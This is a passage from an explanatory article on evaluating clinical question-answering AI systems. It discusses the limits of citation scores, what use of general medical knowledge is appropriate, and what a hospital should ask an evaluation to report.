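A relevant citation can also accompany a false statement. *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) collected 2,800 answers from 28 systems, each rated by three medical students. One question was why an 88-year-old woman who had hit her head received antibiotics. The note recorded a developing pneumonia in one sentence and the start of antibiotics in the next. One system answered that the antibiotics were a precaution against infection after the head injury. It cited four sentences, including the one about starting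 antibiotics but not the one about pneumonia. Its explanation was false, but it would still get a citation F1 of 0.33 because its four citations included one of the two essential sentences.

Across the 28 systems, the ranking by citation F1 agreed only moderately with the students' ranking for use of evidence (rank correlation 0.33 to 0.39). Ranking systems by how closely their answers followed the wording of the essential sentences agreed better (0.55 to 0.66). Soni and Demner-Fushman suggest that most systems choose their citations in a separate step, so the citation score mainly reflects that step. They warn against treating a high citation score as proof that the answer used the evidence. However, the students often disagreed with one another, and a measure based on wording also gives credit to systems that merely copy the note.

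A researcher could test whether an answer depended on the cited sentence by editing or deleting that sentence and asking again. If the model still answered "apixaban" after the researcher had removed every mention of the drug from the prompt, the earlier citation did not show where the answer came from.

Citations are still worth requiring because a doctor can check a cited sentence in seconds. She would have caught the antibiotics mistake by reading the sentence before the cited one. But checking citations won't reveal a note that the system never found. In the ulcer example, the answer "apixaban" would come with a genuine citation to the pneumonia summary.

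### The medical knowledge a model needs

A clinical system still needs some of what it learned in training, if only to understand a note such as "AC held 2/2 GIB." Kim and colleagues required every question in their benchmark to call for both clinical knowledge and the patient's record, because reading a record involves both.

Too little medical knowledge also causes errors. In one answer that Soni and Demner-Fushman examined, a model correctly reported that a patient received antibiotics for pneumonia but added that a chest X-ray had shown low oxygen levels. An X-ray can't measure oxygen, and a model that applied this knowledge would not have combined the X-ray and oxygen findings.

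Clinicians also add general knowledge to their answers. One question in ArchEHR-QA asks why a man needed emergency surgery on his aorta, the body's main artery. The clinician's answer cites the note as evidence of the rupture, then explains without a citation that a patient will die unless surgeons repair a rupture immediately. The explanation helps the family and is true of any such patient. An instruction to add no outside medical knowledge, like the one Hosen and colleagues gave their model, would forbid this explanation if taken literally.

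A model should therefore take facts about the patient from the record. It may use what it learned in training to interpret a note, explain a treatment or warn that something looks unsafe, and much of what some researchers call beneficial memorisation serves these purposes. But the model should not use that knowledge to supply a drug, date or test result that the record lacks.

Some answers draw on both the record and general medical knowledge. If the woman's record doesn't name her blood thinner but shows regular INR tests, which doctors use to adjust the dose of warfarin, a good doctor would infer that she probably took warfarin. A model may do the same if it cites the tests and says that the drug is an inference.

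An evaluation can score an answer's use of the note separately from its use of general knowledge. The medical students in the 2026 study judged whether each answer used the note and whether it used general knowledge properly. In 27.3% of their judgments the answer contained appropriate general knowledge, and in 3.8% it contained wrong or contradictory knowledge. A single score for faithfulness to the note would have penalised both kinds of answer.

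### What an evaluation should report

Before relying on a system, a hospital should ask for an evaluation that includes:

- Scores on the same questions with no notes, other notes only, relevant notes only and all notes, because a single score can't separate guessing from reading or show what happens when a search misses the needed note.
- The share of questions on which the system abstained in each condition, with answerable and unanswerable questions counted separately, because the same score can come from a cautious system or one that guesses freely.
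- The scores from choosing at random and from always giving the most common answer, because a system that barely beats them may know only what is usual.
- Results on notes in which researchers have changed a fact, including changes that require inference, because these show whether the system follows the record when it contradicts the usual pattern.
- Results on some records that were never public, because the system can't have memorised them and its score there without notes shows how far guessing alone can go.
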